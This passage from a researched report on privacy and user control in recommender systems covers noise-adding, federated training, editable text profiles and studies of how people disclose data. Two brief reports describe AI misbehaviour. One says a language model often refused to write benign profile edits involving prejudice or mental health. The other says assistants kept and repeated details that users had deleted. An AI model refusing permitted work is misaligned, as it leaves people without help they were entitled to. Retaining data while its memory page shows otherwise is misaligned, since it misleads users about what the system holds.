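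Some people don't mind sharing their ratings, and a system can learn from those ratings without adding noise. *Controlling privacy in recommender systems* shows, in theory and in tests, that a moderate number of these "public" users is enough for reasonable accuracy without access to anyone else's data. This approach would work less well for Mara if the people who read what she reads are the least willing to share their ratings.

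### Keeping the data on the device

The second stage of McSherry and Mironov's system needs only one person's ratings, so it could run on that person's phone. The bookshop would send the phone the learned vector for each book. The phone would work out Mara's vector from her ratings and rank the books, and her ratings would never leave it. The shop would still see which books she opened or bought.

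Kobsa saw a commercial obstacle to this arrangement. A company may not want to install its recommendation program on every customer's device, because the program often contains confidential business rules.

The shop still has to learn the book vectors from somebody. In federated training, each phone improves a copy of the shared model using its owner's data and sends back only the changes. The changes can reveal a lot. Take Mara's vector from the earlier example, (1.2, −0.5), and suppose the model's prediction for the new novel was 0.6 stars too low. The phone nudges the novel's vector by a small step, say 0.1, times the error, times Mara's vector:

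0.1 × 0.6 × (1.2, −0.5) = (0.072, −0.030)

Only books that Mara has rated get a change, so the server can identify them. It can also work out the direction of her tastes, because 0.072 ÷ −0.030 is −2.4, the same as 1.2 ÷ −0.5.

Secure aggregation hides the separate changes. Mara's phone and Reader A's phone share a secret random number, say 17. Mara's phone adds 17 to its change and Reader A's subtracts it. The server receives two numbers that are meaningless on their own, but their sum is correct. In practice each phone does this with many others. Kobsa describes an earlier, related method in which a community uses encryption to calculate a combined profile and each member's device then makes its own recommendations from it. Parra-Arnau and colleagues say the main weakness of that approach is that it needs enough people to be online and willing to take part.

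The sum itself can reveal one person's changes. If the server controls 19 of the 20 phones in a group, it can subtract their changes from the total to get Mara's. Adding noise protects against this, and it now takes much less noise than before because each of 10,000 phones can add a tiny share. One share is too small to protect anyone, but together the shares equal the noise that a trusted server would have added.

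| Arrangement | What leaves Mara's phone | What others can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations calculated on the phone | Requests for pages and orders | What she opens and buys |
| Federated training | Her changes to the shared model | Which books she rated, and the direction of her tastes |
| Federated training with secure aggregation | Changes hidden by random numbers | The group's total, and hers if the rest of the group is fake |
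| The same, with a little noise from each phone | Hidden, slightly noisy changes | About as much as a trusted server's results would reveal, if enough phones are honest |

None of this helps against someone who can unlock the phone, which now holds the one complete and accurate copy of Mara's profile.

### Text and assistant memory

Noise suits ratings better than the facts an assistant remembers about a person. A rating of 5 can become 3.6 and still be useful, but there is no halfway value between "has a brother with multiple sclerosis" and "has no brother". Averaging over thousands of people also hides the error in any one rating, but an assistant relies on single facts about one person. If it falsely remembers that Mara is vegetarian, it will suggest the wrong dinner.

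Noise can still be added to words, using a method Feyisetan and colleagues published in 2020. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. It adds noise to the numbers and substitutes the word whose list is nearest to the result. "Cycling" might become "running". "Multiple sclerosis" might become "multiple arthritis", which is nonsense and still reveals that the sentence is about an illness. The limits also add up from word to word, as they did for the fifty answers.

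Most practical methods therefore remove or blur details. Suppose an assistant is about to store the sentence "Mara's brother has multiple sclerosis, and she cycles to see him on Sundays".

| Method | Stored text | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | "[Name]'s [relative] has [condition], and she cycles to see him on Sundays" | The assistant cannot give advice about the illness, and the Sunday ride may still identify her |
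| Generalising | "The user regularly visits a relative who has a long-term illness" | Advice becomes general, and Mara has to explain the illness again |
| Rewriting | "The user likes short, practical tips on supporting someone at home" | The facts are gone, but so is any help that depends on them |

Masking is the weakest of the three because a reader can often fill in the blank. If the next memory mentions numb hands and fatigue, a language model will guess the condition. Generalising is also used in k-anonymity, though it is hard to count how many people fit a sentence. Even thorough rewriting has limits. In memory simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, a model still inferred about half of the personal attributes from anonymised summaries. If the assistant's company does the rewriting, it has already read the original, but a small language model on Mara's phone could rewrite the sentence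 before sending it.

Some privacy tools for search engines add fake text instead of blurring the real text. TrackMeNot, a browser add-on, sends invented searches among the real ones. GooPIR sends each real keyword in a batch with others that are equally common. Parra-Arnau and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for "depression", which GooPIR hides among "iPhone" and "elections", and then for "prozac", which it hides among "shirt" and "eclipse". Each batch is ambiguous by itself, but "depression" and "prozac" are the only two words across the batches that belong together. Convincing fakes would have to be consistent with each other over months, and they would then distort the person's recommendations.

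Parra-Arnau and colleagues also describe a way to make a person's interests less specific without adding false ones. A program arranges the interests in a hierarchy, from "health" down to "neurology" and "multiple sclerosis", and reveals only the upper levels. Mara could still get health stories in the news reader without disclosing which illness she follows.

Differential privacy works for text when a model learns from many people's writing. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained this way, and estimated that such training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee covers passages in the training data, but not a memory that an assistant adds to the model's input with each question, because that memory is meant to change the answer.

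### Reading a profile that contains noise

Suppose Mara asks the bookshop for her profile, and her phone has been adding noise to her ratings. She sees four stars for the wartime history, which she rated one star, and a rating for a book on divorce that she has never opened. The profile looks full of mistakes, even though the system is working as intended.

If she corrects the false entries, she undoes the protection. If she changes the four to a one, the shop learns her true rating. If she deletes the divorce book, the shop learns that the entry was fake, and every entry she leaves alone becomes more believable. The principles of fair data use that Kobsa lists include a duty to pass corrections on to everyone who received the wrong version. Applied to deliberate noise, that duty would mean sending Mara's true ratings to every company that had received the false ones.

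Conclusions drawn from false entries are harder to deal with. The shop might infer from the invented rating that Mara is "going through a separation" and tell the advertiser. If she asks why, the shop can point to the rating, which correctly explains how the system reached its false conclusion. Her partner, reading over her shoulder, may not know that the phone invents entries. Mara can credibly deny an entry only if the person reading her profile knows about the noise and believes that it could have produced that entry.

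If Mara's phone adds the noise itself, it can avoid part of this conflict by keeping the accurate profile for her and sending the altered one to the shop. She can correct the accurate copy without telling anyone, but her recommendations, prices and adverts depend on the shop's copy. If she looks at the shop's copy instead, her phone can mark the entries it changed. The shop cannot show those marks on its own page because it must not be able to see them.

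## How can people read and correct the model a system holds of them?

People can read and correct a user model if the system keeps its reasons for each entry, shows the entries in ordinary words, and lets corrections change what the system does next. Programmers have known how to store the reasons since the 1990s. Getting corrections to change the system's behaviour is harder, and most recent research is about that.

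### Questions a person should be able to ask

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, calls such a model scrutable. Kay, in *Learner Control*, defined it as a model whose owner can see both its contents and the processes that led to its conclusions. That gives a person three things to ask about any entry. Mara might ask them about the topic "local politics" in her news reader:

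- What does the system believe? It believes that she follows local politics.
- Why does it believe that? She ticked the topic when she signed up, and she has opened 14 articles about the hospital closure.
- What did that belief change? It moved a story about the town council above the weather forecast this morning.

Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, also imagined a personalised newspaper. Its reader, Jane, gets stories because her model lists an interest in Flipper films and in the music of Carr-Boyd. To explain the films, the newspaper would have to show her the high ratings she gave to similar children's films, and any film orders that an online service had passed on. The music is harder to explain if Jane has never heard of Carr-Boyd, an Australian composer, because the system then has to explain its own vocabulary as well. A maths tutor that lists "minuend" among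 a pupil's weak points has the same problem. (The minuend is the number you subtract from.)

Kay gave several reasons for letting people see the model a system holds of them. People should control information about themselves, and they can spot mistakes, which matters because adaptive systems tend to infer too much from too little. Programmers also take more care if they know that the person described will look. Finally, a visible model spares users the guesswork of "hunting", in which they try to work out how a system behaves while it keeps changing its behaviour to suit them.

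Few systems explain how their beliefs about a user change what that user sees. Czarkowski and Kay (2003), in *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, built such an explanation into Tutor3, a web-based course. Students first answered a page of questions, such as whether they wanted to learn the material or revise it. Each adapted lesson ended with a link, "How was this page adapted to you?", which opened a copy of the lesson with text added because of their answers highlighted in green and text removed because of them in red. A news app could show the headlines it left out in the same way.

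Five people tried Tutor3, and three of them needed help to find the link to its explanation. Most of those who reached the explanation could interpret it and use it to change the lesson. Tutor3's model was easy to explain because it consisted entirely of the student's own answers, with no inferences to justify.

### Storing evidence and interpreting it later

A system can only explain an entry if it has kept the evidence. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) described software that kept a list of evidence for and against every entry. Each item included its source, time and type, such as observed, inferred or stated by the user. Kay used um to build a film adviser and a set of coaches for a text editor, and people with user models seemed to learn more about the editor.

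Personis, which followed in 2002, applies the same idea to a server that many applications share. Personis' *Introduction* describes two operations, "tell" and "ask":

1. An application tells the server something about Mara. The server adds the time, the application's registered name and the type of evidence, and puts the item at the end of a list. It does not calculate anything yet.
2. Later, an application asks for the value of an entry.
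3. A filter selects the evidence that this application may use.
4. A resolver, a small program that interprets evidence, turns the selected items into a value and returns it.

Ordinary user models overwrite a score each time something happens, as when Mara's score for "local health services" rose from 0.4 to 0.6, so the reasons for the score are lost. Personis keeps the evidence in a list and works out a value only when an application requests one, so the same evidence can produce different values for different purposes. One application might receive Mara's location as room 123, and another only as "at work". Conflicting evidence can stay in the list. The server can also work out the value it would have given on an earlier date by ignoring evidence that arrived later.

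### One entry, two resolvers and a correction

Suppose that Mara's server works like this and has collected four items on whether she is likely to change jobs:

| Date | Source | Type | Evidence | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Advertiser | Inferred | Clicked an advert for CV templates | Yes |
| 9 March | News reader | Observed | Read an article on finding work | Yes |
| 16 March | Bookshop | Observed | Looked at an interview guide | Yes |
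| 30 March | Health site | Stated by Mara | Has no plans to leave | No |

When the health site requests the value, the filter passes all four pieces of evidence because the site has the highest level of trust. The default resolver in Personis' *Application Program Interface* uses the most recent piece and returns "no". A resolver that counts votes returns "yes", by three to one. The most recent evidence is a good guide to something that changes often, such as a person's location, while a vote is safer when a single click is weak evidence.

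When the advertiser asks, the filter withholds what Mara told the health site. Three items remain, and both resolvers return "yes".

On 6 April Mara looks at the entry and adds her own evidence, a statement of "no" that every application can see. Two weeks later she clicks on another job advert out of curiosity. The table also includes a resolver that uses Mara's latest statement if there is one and otherwise counts votes.

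| Resolver | Health site, before the correction | Advertiser, before the correction | Both, after the correction | Both, after the new click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest item | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mara's statements first | No | Yes | No | No |

With the majority rule, Mara's correction is outvoted three to one and changes nothing. With the latest-item rule, it lasts only until her next careless click. The correction persists only if the resolver gives priority to what she says. In Personis, an application may choose its resolver from those the model allows, so Mara's control depends heavily on which ones those are.

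Giving the owner's statements priority has a drawback too. If Mara starts looking for a job in the autumn and forgets about her statement, her answer in the model will stay "no" whatever she reads or buys. People are also unreliable sources of information about themselves, as Rich observed. A cautious server could keep her answer but show her the evidence against it and prompt her to confirm or change it.

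### From vectors to sentences

An evidence list works only if each entry has a name, and the numbers in a learned vector have no names. If the bookshop let Mara edit her vector, (1.2, −0.5), and she changed −0.5 to 0.5, her prediction for the new novel would fall from 1.4 points above her average to 1.0. The predictions for thousands of other books would also change, and she could not foresee which would rise and which would fall.

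In 2022, Filip Radlinski and colleagues proposed replacing the vector with a natural-language profile, a readable description, based on what a person did, that the system uses to make recommendations. Mara's profile might say that she enjoys gardening memoirs and practical books about old bicycles, and seldom likes books about war. Earlier systems filled keywords into fixed templates (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025, *SciNUP*), but language models can write a fluent paragraph.

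In 2024, Jerome Ramos and colleagues built a recommender that uses two models. The first, a language model, reads a person's past reviews and writes a profile of that person. The second, trained on known ratings, receives the profile and the title of a film or hotel and predicts how many stars the person would give it. The person can edit the profile before the prediction, and the second model receives no other information about them.

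### Accuracy compared with ordinary recommenders

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated that work using the original profiles, which Ramos and colleagues had generated with Llama 2, a model that anyone can download. At first the results looked nearly as good as those of an ordinary recommender based on learned vectors. The typical error with the profiles was 0.95 stars on Amazon film reviews, against 0.93 for the ordinary recommender, and 0.81 against 0.79 on TripAdvisor reviews.

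These tests covered only items that each person had already chosen and reviewed. A real recommender has to find the few items a person would choose among thousands they would ignore. For each of 200 users, Mamie and van den Bergh therefore mixed one item the user had liked with 99 they had never interacted with, and checked where each recommender ranked the liked item. A score of 1 means it came top of the list, and random ordering would average 0.5.

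| Recommender | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender trained to rank items | 0.81 |
| The most popular items, the same for everyone | 0.70 |
| Ordinary recommender trained to predict stars | 0.55 |
| Natural-language profile and item title | 0.54 |
| Natural-language profile, item title and description | 0.51 |

The text profile did worse than a bestseller list. The ordinary recommender trained to predict star ratings did almost as badly, so Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training method more than the text. Every training example was an item that somebody had picked, so the training data never paired a person with something that did not suit them. The model could predict ratings well by learning which people rate generously and which items get high ratings.

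A text profile can also be combined with a stronger recommender. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built one such system, CCBR, in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*. One model describes each item from its photo, trailer or sound, without seeing its title. Another merges the descriptions of everything a person has chosen into one profile. A program then turns the profile into numbers, and is trained to make them resemble the vector that an ordinary recommender has learned for the same person. The ordinary recommender then uses these numbers to score items.

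Öncel and colleagues compared CCBR with seven ordinary recommenders on three collections. Their main measure, NDCG, rewards a system for placing items that the person really chose near the top of a list of 100. CCBR scored lower in all 21 comparisons:

| Collection | Loss against the seven ordinary recommenders |
|---|---|
| Films, described from trailers | 3% to 6% |
| Clothes, described from photos | 3% to 18% |
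| Music, described from sound | 9% to 32% |

The researchers conclude that CCBR does not significantly reduce performance, which is fair for films but hard to accept for music. A paragraph can record that someone likes slow piano pieces, but it loses the exact list of recordings they played, and collaborative filtering works best with such lists. CCBR did beat TEARS, an earlier recommender with editable summaries, in all six comparisons.

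CCBR also lets an operator who wants more accuracy replace the text profile with a vector built from the user's history. The user could then read and edit a profile that does not affect the recommendations.

### How far an edit moves the recommendations

Mamie and van den Bergh changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, and had the model rate 110 films from each of three genres. Predicted ratings rose in all three genres, by 0.07 stars on average. Crime films gained slightly more than the others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Their share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%. Another edit, which added action scenes to the romantic comedies, raised predicted ratings in all three genres by about 0.2 stars.

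The researchers then shifted the model's internal representation of the user towards crime films directly, without editing the text. The probability that the user preferred crime, as estimated by a simple classifier from this representation, rose from 6% to 100%, but the average rating of crime films went from 4.00 to 3.98. According to the paper, an edit controls "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended". The paper still recommends editing the profile as a way to steer predictions, which these results do not support.

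Editing a person's profile in CCBR changed the list of recommended films. Öncel and colleagues had a language model add or remove one genre in a profile, leaving the rest of the text alone, and then counted the films of that genre in the top 20. Removing a genre made its films clearly rarer and adding one made them more common, though by different amounts. The number of dramas was hard to change in either direction because half of the films in the collection are labelled as drama. Edits changed CCBR's lists more than they changed those of TEARS.

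Genres are the easiest case, since most shops already let customers filter by genre. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) also tested subtler requests. They used 19 genres and 75 content warnings from a website that records, for example, whether a dog dies in a film. For each genre or warning, they edited ten people's profiles to ask for more of it and, separately, for less, giving 940 cases in each direction. In each case, a general-purpose language model ranked 100 films, half of which had the feature.

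Their measure is the AUC, here the chance that a film with the feature ranks above a film without it. On average a request for more raised that chance by 4.8 percentage points, and a request for less lowered it by 2.7 points. Most edits therefore worked in the right direction, but a user would hardly notice. The effect was larger for genres than for warnings:

| Subject of the edit | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
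|---|---|---|
| Genres | +11.0 points | −6.5 points |
| Content warnings | +3.2 points | −1.7 points |
| Genres, with the fact added to each film's description | +16.6 points | −15.0 points |
| Content warnings, with the fact added to each film's description | +12.1 points | −17.2 points |

The lower half of the table shows much of the reason for the weakness. The language model could interpret the request but lacked the information to tell which films it applied to, because a short plot description seldom mentions the dog. When the researchers added that fact to each description, requests to avoid a content warning became ten times as effective. A company that wants its customers' edits to work may need to improve its film records more than its customer records.

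The language model also often refused to write an edit or badly misinterpreted it, especially when the request was for more content involving prejudice, graphic scenes or mental health. The researchers dropped 53 of their original 128 warnings for this reason.

Another difficulty is that asking for less of a topic can produce more of it. Many recommenders compare texts by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists. When Zhou and colleagues used this method, a request for less of a topic moved films on that topic up by 4.7 points. "Does not want horror" mentions horror, so it resembles a horror film's description more closely than a text that leaves the word out does. Öncel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewrote "enjoys horror" as "dislikes horror". CCBR responded consistently only after they had trained it on profiles that included dislikes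 as well as likes.

The edits did little harm to the rest of the ranking, but it was not very accurate to begin with. Zhou and colleagues tracked the film that each person actually watched next. Before any edit, it ranked about 20th among the 50 films that matched it on the edited feature, while random order would have put it about 25th. Edits moved it by between zero and three places on average.

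### An edit inside a production system

All of these experiments used stored data and simulated edits. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. Parts of it have operated for more than a year. Instagram users see a list of interests in a feature called Your Algorithm and can add or remove entries.

A language model proposes interests based on a user's recent activity. The software then searches the user's history for posts that support each interest and drops any interest with fewer than three. It treats two interests as duplicates if the same posts support both. The user sees some of the remaining interests and can add or remove them. These changes go into a separate record that later inferences cannot overwrite, as in Mara's example.

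Suppose Mara adds "canal restoration", though she has never watched a video about canals.

1. **Storage.** Instagram tidies the phrase and checks it against its rules on sensitive and harmful content. If the phrase fails, Mara sees an error message. Otherwise it takes effect at once.
2. **Candidate selection.** The recommender first has to find a pool of videos that it might show. It searches for the phrase and for variants that suit Mara's profile, and it looks for videos whose numerical representation is close to that of the phrase. For an interest with a history, it would also look for videos similar to the posts behind it. A generative model can suggest more.
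3. **Topic check.** A small model scores how well each video fits the phrase and discards the poor matches. The rest join the videos that the recommender would have considered anyway.
4. **Ranking.** Canal videos would normally lose to videos that resemble what Mara has watched before. The system gives them a temporary bonus and can reserve a few of the top places for them.
5. **Display.** Instagram counts the canal videos Mara has seen recently, including any that the ordinary recommender found by itself. If the count is high, the system holds back, so that canals do not take over her screen. When it falls, the system searches for more.

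The edit doesn't change the recommender's parameters. If Mara likes the canal videos, her reactions enter her ordinary history, and the recommender learns from them as it does from the rest of that history.

Guo and colleagues tested these layers by randomly assigning Instagram users to five groups. The first group had the full system, and each later group had one more layer removed. The researchers measured how often adding an interest led to at least one matching video on the same day.

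| Layer removed, in this order | Further loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking bonus | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top places | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted topics | No measurable change |
| Search for candidates that match the interest | 13.7 points |
| All of them together | 33.5 points |

The 33.5-point total is the firmest result, and it shows that the edits changed what people saw. Removing the layers in another order could have divided those points differently. Rewriting a profile would have had much less effect if the company had not also rebuilt the steps that follow it.

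The paper also gives a higher figure, reporting that users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. This average comes from normal operation with no comparison group, so it includes some videos that would have appeared anyway. If the full system performed about as well in the experiment, users would have received a matching video for roughly 46% of new interests without any of the layers.

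Instagram already filtered out topics that users had removed. A separate randomised experiment added a step that also pushed down videos similar to the removed topic. Compared with the old filter, this cut the share of removed topics that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days. The paper does not give the share that still reappeared.

People liked 11.55% of the videos they had asked for, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they skipped the requested videos slightly more often and watched them for 10% less time. Meta ran all these tests on its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

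In another study, 393 users judged 7,261 of the interests on their lists and rated about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from posts they had looked at without being interested, and 29% were interests that had passed. Mara's reading about multiple sclerosis would fall into the first group. Even a complete record of behaviour can be wrong about the person, so a system needs some way for people to correct its model of them.

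CLEAR lets users answer only some of Kay's questions. They see short labels for what Instagram has inferred about them. The software has a record of which posts led to each label and uses those posts to filter interests and find videos, but the paper does not describe showing them to users. Instagram also shows only part of its list, and the rest of the recommender's internal state stays hidden.

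### A readable profile is readable by others

A thief who steals Mara's vector, (1.2, −0.5), learns little from it alone. The vector protects her only weakly, though, because a thief who also had the bookshop's vectors for its books could calculate which books suit her. A thief could simply read a paragraph about her, and one with a million such paragraphs could search them for "multiple sclerosis". Text also makes it easier to identify the person behind a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues began their search for forum users by having a language model summarise each account, and a stolen profile would already contain that summary.

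Scrutability adds to the damage because the system has to keep evidence. Personis has a command that exports a branch of a person's model with every item of evidence in it. Mara could use it to check her file, but someone logged in as her could also use it to copy the file with its dates and sources, which would reveal much more than a simple score of 0.6.

Designers can limit what other people see by separating the overview of a profile from the evidence behind it. Kay argued that people need an overview of a large model as well as tools for looking at the detail. A service could show the overview freely but ask for the password again before opening the evidence. That would keep the evidence from a colleague who glanced at an open laptop, but not from a partner who knows the password.

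### A summary can misstate the evidence

If Mara reads four pages about multiple sclerosis, a language model might write that she "is managing multiple sclerosis". That sentence leaves out the number of pages and any sign of doubt. Checking each claim against the person's history helps, but the check makes mistakes too. Meta used a language model to check whether posts supported the interests paired with them, and 77.2% of the pairs passed. If Instagram told people "we think this because you watched that", the explanation would be wrong for more than one pair in five.

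Stricter checks also make profiles less complete. When Guo and colleagues compared profiles with a reference list written by a language model, requiring three supporting posts raised the share of correct interests from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the reference list that the profiles covered from 46.2% to 28.7%. In a separate test, only 54.4% of people's past activity matched any interest in their profile. Mara could therefore approve every line of her profile without seeing any interest that matched nearly half of the activity the recommender had learned from.

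A profile that describes someone well does not necessarily produce good recommendations. Arustashvili and Balog cite a study of music listeners in which the two were only weakly related. Mara might make her profile more accurate without getting better recommendations.

### What an edit leaves behind

Correcting a profile does not by itself delete the data behind it. Personis adds Mara's "no" to the list with the three items that point to "yes", and keeps all four on file unless she removes them. On Instagram, removing an interest makes matching videos rarer, but the posts that led to it stay in her history. To delete that history, she would need a separate tool or the legal right to erasure.

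The system may even have to keep a new record to respect Mara's wishes. If it only deleted a health topic from her list, the language model could find the same posts next week and propose the topic again. To prevent that, the system stores an instruction that she does not want the topic. Someone who reads that instruction learns that the topic once applied to her, or at least that it bothers her.

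Mara's correction does not change copies stored elsewhere. The next time the advertiser asks her server whether she may change jobs, it will get the corrected value, provided the resolver uses her statement. But the advertiser may have stored the old answer on its own computers in March and never ask again. Personis offers a partial remedy by letting the owner attach a rule to an entry, so that the system contacts an outside web address whenever new evidence arrives. Mara's server could use such rules to send her correction to every application that had read the old value. Each application would still have to act on the message, and the server could not check whether it had.

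## Do people use these controls, and do the controls work?

Most people say they want control over what a system knows about them, but researchers have seldom measured how many use it. When people edit a profile, the system's results sometimes get worse. In mid-2026, testers found that AI assistants kept details their memory pages did not show, and that some repeated those details after the testers had deleted everything.

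### Weighing a benefit today against a harm next year

When the bookshop asks Mara whether she is interested in neurology, she can weigh better recommendations against the harm that might follow. Mary Culnan, who studies information privacy, called this comparison the privacy calculus. In its simplest form, Mara should answer if

benefit > probability of harm × size of harm

Kobsa explained in 2007 why people often misjudge privacy decisions. They underestimate how easily someone could identify them from a few details. They seldom know what a company does with their data, since fewer than 1% of visitors open a site's privacy statement. They may also give too much weight to small benefits now and too little to harm later, as the economist Alessandro Acquisti has argued.

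A common formula for that last effect divides a benefit or harm by 1 + k × delay, where k measures impatience. Suppose good recommendations are worth 1 to Mara, answering would lead to a harm of 3 a year later, and her k is 0.25 per month.

| When Mara decides | Benefit as she feels it | Harm as she feels it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before she needs a book | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 12) = 0.25 | 3 ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 24) = 0.43 | Refuse |
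| While she is looking for a book | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 3 ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 12) = 0.75 | Answer |

Mara answers a privacy survey when the choice is still distant, as in the top row, but the bookshop asks for her information when the choice is immediate, as in the bottom row. She can therefore be sincere in the survey and still answer the shop's question.

What people say about privacy is a poor predictor of what they do. Since the early 1980s, surveys have sorted people into "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned", in a ratio of roughly 1:2:1. Kobsa reports that when a real site asks for data, the fundamentalists do not act much differently from the others. In a 2001 experiment by Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, shoppers who had said they cared about privacy still told a sales program a great deal about themselves.

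People readily disclose their tastes and hobbies, and are most reluctant to give contact details and card numbers. Bernardo Huberman and colleagues found that people are also more reluctant to disclose a trait, such as their weight or salary, the further it is from what their group considers desirable. Kobsa therefore advises designers to offer open-ended answers such as "250 pounds and above", so that nobody has to type an embarrassing number.

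### Explaining each question where the shop asks it

In one survey that Kobsa cites, 63% of the people who had lied to a website or refused to answer said they would have given the information if the site had explained its use beforehand and they had been comfortable with that use. *Impacts of Contextualized Communication of Privacy Practices and Personalization Benefits* (Kobsa and Teltzrow, 2005) tested whether such explanations lead people to give information in practice.

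The researchers recruited 58 students in Berlin and told them they were testing a new version of a well-known online bookshop, which would receive their data. The site asked 32 optional questions about their interests, including a few about politics, religion, sexual preferences in literature and venereal disease. A counter showed how many books still matched, starting at a million and falling as people answered. At the end everyone saw the same 50 books at a 70% discount and could buy one. Buyers had to give their name, address and payment details, which the researchers checked against the identity and bank cards the students had brought.

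Both groups could open the shop's ordinary privacy policy. One group also saw two short notes beside each question, headed "What are your benefits?" and "What happens with your data?" After excluding six people, the researchers had 26 in each group:

| Measure | Privacy policy only | Notes beside each question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 84% | 91% |
| Answers given, out of all possible answers | 56% | 67% |
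| People who bought a book | 15 of 26 | 20 of 26 |
| Agreement that their data helped the shop choose books (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.40 |

The researchers calculated that the differences in the first two rows had less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. This overstates the evidence because their test treated each group's 832 questions as separate observations, when they came from only 26 people and a few talkative people could shift the total. The difference in purchases had a probability of 7%, which is not significant by the usual standard.

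The bottom row is a reason not to see these notes purely as a privacy measure. Both groups saw identical books, chosen without using anyone's data, but the group with the notes believed more strongly that their data had helped the shop choose. Explanations can make people more willing to disclose data without increasing the benefit they get from doing so.

Kobsa and Teltzrow point out that the shop's policy was fairly strict, and that clearly explaining a worse policy might put people off. They repeated the experiment under the name of a less respected shop. The notes had a similar effect, but people disclosed and bought less in both groups. Other experiments have found that explanations do not increase disclosure, and that people who value their privacy highly withhold information no matter what the service offers them.

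### Are people franker under a pseudonym?

Some designers of pseudonymous systems expected pseudonyms to improve personalisation as well as protect users. If the health site knows Mara only as "Heron", she might tell it more, and it could then give her better advice. In 2007 Kobsa wrote that this claim had little empirical support.

The Berlin experiment does not isolate the effect of pseudonyms, because the notes promising that the shop would store an answer under a pseudonym also described the benefits of answering.

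Later evidence supports part of the claim. In a 2016 online experiment by Xiao Ma, Jeff Hancock and Mor Naaman, people were more willing to share personal content on social media when they were anonymous than when they used their real names, especially if the content was negative. Even when anonymous, they became less willing to share as the content grew more intimate.

The audience in that experiment was other people, such as friends or strangers nearby. Mara may hide her symptoms from her neighbours because she fears gossip, and a pseudonym removes that fear. With the health site, she may worry instead about whom it sells her data to or what it will infer. A pseudonym helps there only if she understands how it works and trusts it. Being more frank would also make her pseudonym easier to trace.

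### What happens when people see their own profiles

*Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour* (Cheverst, Byun and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that learned when to turn on an office worker's fan or heater. The system showed the worker its rules and the sensor readings behind them, and the worker could switch a rule off. In an early version, people had to report every time they opened a window or turned on the fan. They found this too much work, so the researchers installed sensors instead.

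Four of the developers used the system in their own offices for about a month. They and 26 other people, most of whom had never used it, then answered a questionnaire. More than 90% wanted to be able to control such a system, and 75% wanted it to ask before acting. But more than 60% strongly preferred to see the history it had collected "occasionally and only when I request it". Of the respondents, 69% found a sentence such as "I turned on the fan because the temperature is hot" a clear explanation, while 10% found a table of rules clear.

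Most of these people were imagining how they would behave, so the survey shows that they value being able to look at their data, but not whether they would. Over 60% would let such a system learn their habits at home, but only 13% would at work.

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested a news site, YourNews, that let readers see and edit their profiles. The site represented a reader's interests as a list of keywords from the articles they had opened, with the important words in larger type. Readers could remove a word with one click or type in new ones, and the recommendations changed at once. Ten graduate students, playing the part of analysts, collected news on two subjects, school shootings and contaminated food. Each student used the editable profile for one subject and a version that hid the profile for the other.

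The students preferred the editable profile and trusted it more, but they did worse with it. *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization*, a 2007 blog post, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "all objective performance parameters are lower on average" for the editable version. Those parameters covered the quality of the recommendations and the completeness and relevance of what the students collected.

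An edit can easily do harm in a system like this. YourNews scored each article by how closely its keywords matched the profile's. Suppose Mara's profile for the food story has the words "coli" with weight 4 and "spinach" with weight 3. An article about a recall of infected spinach has "coli" at 3 and "spinach" at 4, and an article on washing hands has "coli" at 4 and "hygiene" at 3. YourNews calculated the score as the bookshop calculates the similarity of two readers, but without subtracting averages first:

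| Article | Score with the full profile | Score after Mara removes "spinach" |
|---|---|---|
| Spinach recall | (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 | (4 × 3) ÷ (4 × 5) = 0.60 |
| Washing hands | (4 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.64 | (4 × 4) ÷ (4 × 5) = 0.80 |

Mara removed "spinach" from her profile because she has no interest in the vegetable, but the word was there because it identified the articles she needed. The best of those articles has now dropped to second place.

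Ten students are too few to show how large the loss is, but other evidence also suggests a loss. Ahn and colleagues describe an earlier study of news profiles in which users' changes improved poor profiles but typically harmed good ones. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky tested another news site with editable profiles and also concluded that people should edit them with caution.

Showing people the effect of a change may help. In an experiment with 129 people (Schaffer, 2015), edits worked better when the recommendations responded immediately. Participants could then find and remove the entries that were causing poor recommendations. But the immediate response also made people think the recommendations were more accurate, whether or not they were. As in the Berlin bookshop, satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a control works. YourNews also responded immediately, so an immediate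 response alone does not prevent bad edits.

### How many people edit their profiles without a prompt

In all these experiments, the researchers showed people their profiles and asked them to use them. Users of a real service may never open the profile page. In 2025 Ruixuan Sun and colleagues added editable summaries of people's tastes to a working film recommender for eight weeks. They found lasting gaps between the interests people recognised in themselves and those the system had inferred, so users had plenty to correct.

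Guo and colleagues measured what happened after people added an interest to their editable list on Instagram, and asked 393 users to check their lists. Neither result shows what share of users ever open the list or leave a wrong entry there because they never see it.

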